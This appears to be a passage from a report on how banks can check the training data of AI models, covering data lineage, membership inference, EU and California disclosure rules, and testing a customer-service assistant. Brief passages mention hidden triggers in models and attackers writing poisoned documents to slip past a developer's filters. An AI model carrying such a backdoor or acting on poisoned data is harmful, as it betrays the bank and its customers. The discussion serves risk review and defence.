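The calculation also depends on the 10%, which is hard to measure. The validator needs transcripts that the model certainly didn't train on but that otherwise resemble the 3,100. If she uses newer calls, they may mention products that didn't exist before, and the model will predict them less well for that reason alone. She could then conclude that the team trained on the 3,100 when she had only detected that they were older. A better comparison would be calls from the same period that the team set aside at random before training, but customers who refuse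 consent may talk about different things from those who give it.

When a general-purpose model's corpus is secret, outsiders usually can't be sure that a particular old document was left out, so they have little to calibrate the test with. The signal is probably also weak, because the model may have been trained on a document only once among trillions of tokens. Repeated passages leave a stronger trace, as the experiments on copying showed, so membership inference should work best on a small dataset used several times in training, as in fine-tuning.

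It can be unclear what counts as a document being in the training data. If the corpus contains only a reworded version of a document, the original was not in the training data, but the model may have learned everything in it. A negative test result also doesn't show that the document was absent, because training on it may have left no detectable trace in the model. A developer therefore can't use such a test to prove that it excluded certain data.

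### Is lineage worth the effort?

There is a strong case that lineage has to come before any other review of data. Whether a validator reads a random sample of memos, counts how often the longer answer wins or searches for a lending rule, she needs to know that the model trained on the file she is checking. When she traces a bad memo to 35 training examples, the team can remove them and retrain the model only if it can rebuild the original dataset. Lineage records can also include facts that don't show in the text, such as which model wrote it.

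The opposing worry is that banks will keep complete records of the wrong thing. Experience with BCBS 239 gives some evidence for this. The Basel Committee found that certain banks considered themselves "fully compliant" while still struggling with systemic data problems that would take years to repair. Most of these banks had interpreted the principles narrowly. This shows how easily a bank can be satisfied with its records while its data are still poor. It doesn't show that full compliance is worthless, because supervisors disagreed that these banks had achieved it. The risk is greater for training data, because even a perfect record wouldn't show how the model behaves.

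The lineage record for the 45,500 transcripts fits on one page, and a computer can calculate the hashes in seconds, so a bank has no good reason not to keep one for data it assembles itself. A validator could reasonably refuse to start her review without it. But she shouldn't count a complete record as evidence that the model is sound, and she probably shouldn't spend time checking hashes if that leaves her less time to test the model's replies.

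## What can a bank learn about the training data of a model it buys?

A validator can check hashes and read transcripts when the bank assembled the training data itself. More often, the bank pays to use a general-purpose model on the developer's computers and sees neither the model's training data nor its parameters. The bank may also buy through another company, such as a software firm that sells a customer-service assistant built on the developer's model.

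### The Federal Reserve's advice on vendor models

The Federal Reserve accepts in its April guidance that a vendor may withhold code, data or methodology as proprietary, but says the principles of model risk management still apply. A bank should understand the vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. It should also monitor the model and compare its output with real outcomes.

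A bank that buys a scorecard can ask the vendor which loans it was built from, even if the vendor keeps the formula secret. A year later, the bank can compare the predicted defaults with the actual ones, a check that doesn't depend on the vendor's honesty.

The guidance excludes generative AI, so it applies to a customer-service assistant only by analogy. The analogy is weak because the developer has no sample of bank customers to describe and because a chat, unlike a loan, doesn't end in a default or a repayment. Somebody has to read the replies and judge them, which would take about 42 hours a month for 500 chats at five minutes each.

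The Federal Reserve also warns of aggregate risk, which arises when several models rely on the same data or assumptions. If a bank's assistant, memo tool and fraud software all use the same general-purpose model, a flaw in that model's training data could affect all of them. The validator should therefore ask every vendor which model and version its product uses. According to CNA, US examiners have been asking banks a similar question about their AI vendors' subcontractors.

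### The public summary required by EU law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the format. The summary is meant mainly for copyright holders and people whose personal data a developer may have used. The Commission also hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to assess the diversity of the model's training data.

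The summary covers every stage of training, but not in much detail. For each type of content, developers choose one of three broad size ranges, so a corpus of 11 trillion tokens and one of 100 trillion fall in the same range. They don't have to disclose the exact mixture or name the works they used. The requirement for crawled websites is confusing. In a footnote, the Commission describes a list of the top 10% of domains by amount of content, but in the main text it asks for a summary of that list in "narrative form".

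The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. The AI Office will check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but not whether it used particular content, so a false entry could go unnoticed, as it could in a datasheet.

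Enforcement seems to have led developers to publish summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four summaries in January. In late August, the AI Office sent formal questions to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appeared to need one but didn't have it.

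### Two published summaries

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, are each only a few pages long.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each | Not applicable |
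| Newest data | August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Websites crawled | Types only, such as research archives and government sites | Types only, such as technical documentation and mathematics sites |
| Text and images from other models | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | From unnamed models |
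| Users' conversations | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | From users who sent feedback or gave permission |
| Other sources | Examples of office work by professionals | Physical texts that the company acquired |

The bank can tell from the dates that the training data doesn't cover later changes, such as a change to its overdraft fee in September 2026. But Anthropic writes that "some data" runs up to July, so the data may also lack a change made in June.

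A bank can also learn from OpenAI's list of models. Traits can pass from one model to another through training data, so a bank that keeps GPT-5.5 as a backup for Astra shouldn't assume that the two will fail independently.

In one entry, OpenAI gives the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026 and names only its own crawler, GPTBot, but the company was founded in 2015. Presumably someone else collected the earliest pages, or the dates refer to something other than the crawl, and a validator could ask which explanation is correct.

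Neither company says what share of the text is about banking or in any particular language. A statement such as "38% of the text comes from forums" would be more precise than anything about the mixture in either summary.

AIAL gave Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gave Claude Opus 5's a C and a D+. The summary for Apertus, an open model from a Swiss public initiative, got an A and an A+, so a much fuller summary is possible. But an open project has fewer secrets to protect, and AIAL graded usefulness largely with copyright holders in mind, not banks.

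### Documents that the public doesn't see

The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation for authorities and to give some of it to downstream providers, which are companies that build the model into their own AI systems. A bank that builds its own assistant would probably qualify. If a bank buys a finished assistant from a software firm, that firm would receive the documentation, and the bank would have to negotiate for a copy.

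The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. It includes a *Model Documentation Form* that marks who each item is intended for. Developers should give downstream providers the items intended for them without waiting for a request, while authorities have to request theirs through the AI Office.

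Under the Act's annexes, both groups can learn the type of data, where they came from and how the developer cleaned or filtered them. Only the authorities can also learn how much data the developer used, their main characteristics, how the developer selected them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias. A validator would want to know all of this, particularly how the developer looked for bias.

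Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. A downstream provider can complain to the AI Office if a developer withholds documentation that it owes the provider. The office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

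### California's AB 2013

A US bank can read the EU summaries online, but it may have no right to the documentation for downstream providers. The closest American equivalent is AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources, any personal information in them, and how they further the system's intended purpose.

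Disclosures about purpose could have given a validator something close to a stated assumption, because a developer might explain why it expected certain data to improve the system at certain tasks. But the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic were general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). AB 2013 also has no enforcement clause, so the state would presumably have to rely on its law against unfair business practices.

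xAI, the developer of Grok, sued in December 2025 to block the law. In early March, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement while the case continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge didn't rule on whether the law is constitutional, only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's arguments at a hearing on 18 November, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, so the law still applies in full.

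### How much developers disclose overall

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, reports that companies tended to score poorly on disclosing both how they acquired data and what it contained.

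The researchers changed some of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fall in the average doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. Most of the EU summaries appeared after this edition, the latest available, so some scores might be higher now.

A company's score is a poor guide to what a bank can find out about a specific model. IBM scored 95, but AIAL couldn't find EU summaries for four of IBM's Granite models. A validator should look for documents on the exact version she is reviewing.

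### A file for a customer-service assistant

Suppose a bank builds an assistant on a rented general-purpose model. The assistant answers customers' questions, looks up fees in the bank's documents, and can access a customer's account once they have logged in. Before launch, the bank wants to make five claims about the assistant.

| Claim | Developer's disclosure | Bank's own data review | Testing | Monitoring |
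|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gives current fees correctly | Only the age of the training data | Yes, of the documents it looks up | Yes | Yes |
| It serves customers as well in Polish as in English | At most, that the data include Polish | Partly, from past messages | Yes | Yes, if staff check enough Polish chats |
| It passes reports of fraud to a person | No | Only as a source of test cases | Yes, within limits | Partly, because staff have to find missed reports |
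| It never reveals one customer's details to another | Partly, if it covers training on users' chats | Yes, of the records it can open | Partly | Partly |
| It has no hidden trigger | No | Only for data the bank adds | Barely | Usually only after something goes wrong |

The bank's own data review is most useful for the claim about fees. The Commission doesn't require developers to cover documents that a model looks up while running, and in this case the bank wrote them. The validator can read them all and may find two fee sheets with different overdraft charges. She can correct the error before a customer sees it.

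OpenAI's summary mentions "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages, which is encouraging for Polish but too vague to support the claim. The validator could ask the assistant 400 questions in English and 400 in Polish. If it gets 4% wrong in English and 9% wrong in Polish, the five-percentage-point gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The bank then has to improve the assistant or drop the claim.

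She could test the claim about fraud with 300 messages based on old complaints. If the assistant passes all 300 to a person, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such messages. For a bank with 2,000 fraud reports a year, that could still mean almost 20 missed reports. The result applies only to messages like the ones she used.

An assistant could leak customer details because its model was trained on them or because it opened the wrong account. The bank can forbid the developer to train on its customers' chats, but it would have to trust the developer to comply. The bank can control access to accounts by using its own software, rather than the model, to determine which records the assistant can open. It can then test that software in the ordinary way.

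None of the four kinds of evidence can support the claim that the model has no hidden trigger, so the bank shouldn't make it. The bank could instead claim that the assistant can't move money or change a customer's address without a person's approval. That is a stated assumption about the bank's own systems, and the bank can test it without knowing anything about the training data.

### When the developer updates the model

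These findings apply to one version of the model. OpenAI's summary gives a single description of the types and quantities of data for Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so an update could change how the assistant behaves without changing those entries. The bank needs a contract that requires notice of updates, a term the National Law Review recommends in its article on the OCC's November framework.

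The bank should then repeat its tests. Suppose the old version answered 380 of 400 questions correctly and the new one answers 368. The validator compares the answers one by one and finds that the update fixed eight mistakes and introduced 20. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. She can also read the 20 new mistakes to see whether they all concern the same product.

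### Why developers withhold data, and how reviewers answer

Developers argue that their data are trade secrets. In its lawsuit, xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The argument has some merit, because the Olmo 3 team had to train many small models to find a good data mixture, and a competitor could copy a published mixture without repeating that work.

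CAIDP, which supports the California law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This is a good argument for disclosing sources. It is a weaker argument for disclosing the mixture, which is the developer's own work, but a bank has little use for the exact mixture anyway.

Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason for secrecy, because a list of websites could become evidence against them. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) notes that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and that Anthropic's summaries don't name the sites it crawled. The EU requires summaries partly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights, so the risk of a lawsuit hardly justifies a vague one. These cases also matter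 to a bank because a court order could force a vendor to withdraw a model the bank depends on.

Developers can also argue that openness helps attackers, since someone who knew exactly how a developer filters its corpus could write poisoned documents that pass the filters. This is a good reason to keep the filters confidential, but not to withhold the main sources, because both companies already name Common Crawl.

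Most of these objections are to publishing the corpus, which a validator doesn't need. A developer could let an independent auditor search it under a confidentiality agreement and report only the answers. The AI Office can already demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. Banks can't do that, but they could share an auditor. If 40 banks each had 25 phrases to look up, the 1,000 searches would take less than ten minutes on an index like the one Xu and colleagues built.

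Knowing whether the training data contained test questions or a particular lending rule would help a validator interpret her tests, but she would still need to test the model on her 300 fraud messages. Developers might still refuse to allow the searches, because a court could order the auditor to hand over its findings in a copyright case, and enough searches could reveal much about the sources.

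Confidential access also leaves out the public. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in its brief on the xAI case that governments should have substantial freedom to require accurate information about commercial products, according to its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*. A customer misled by the assistant also has an interest in how the developer trained it, but she can't hire an auditor.
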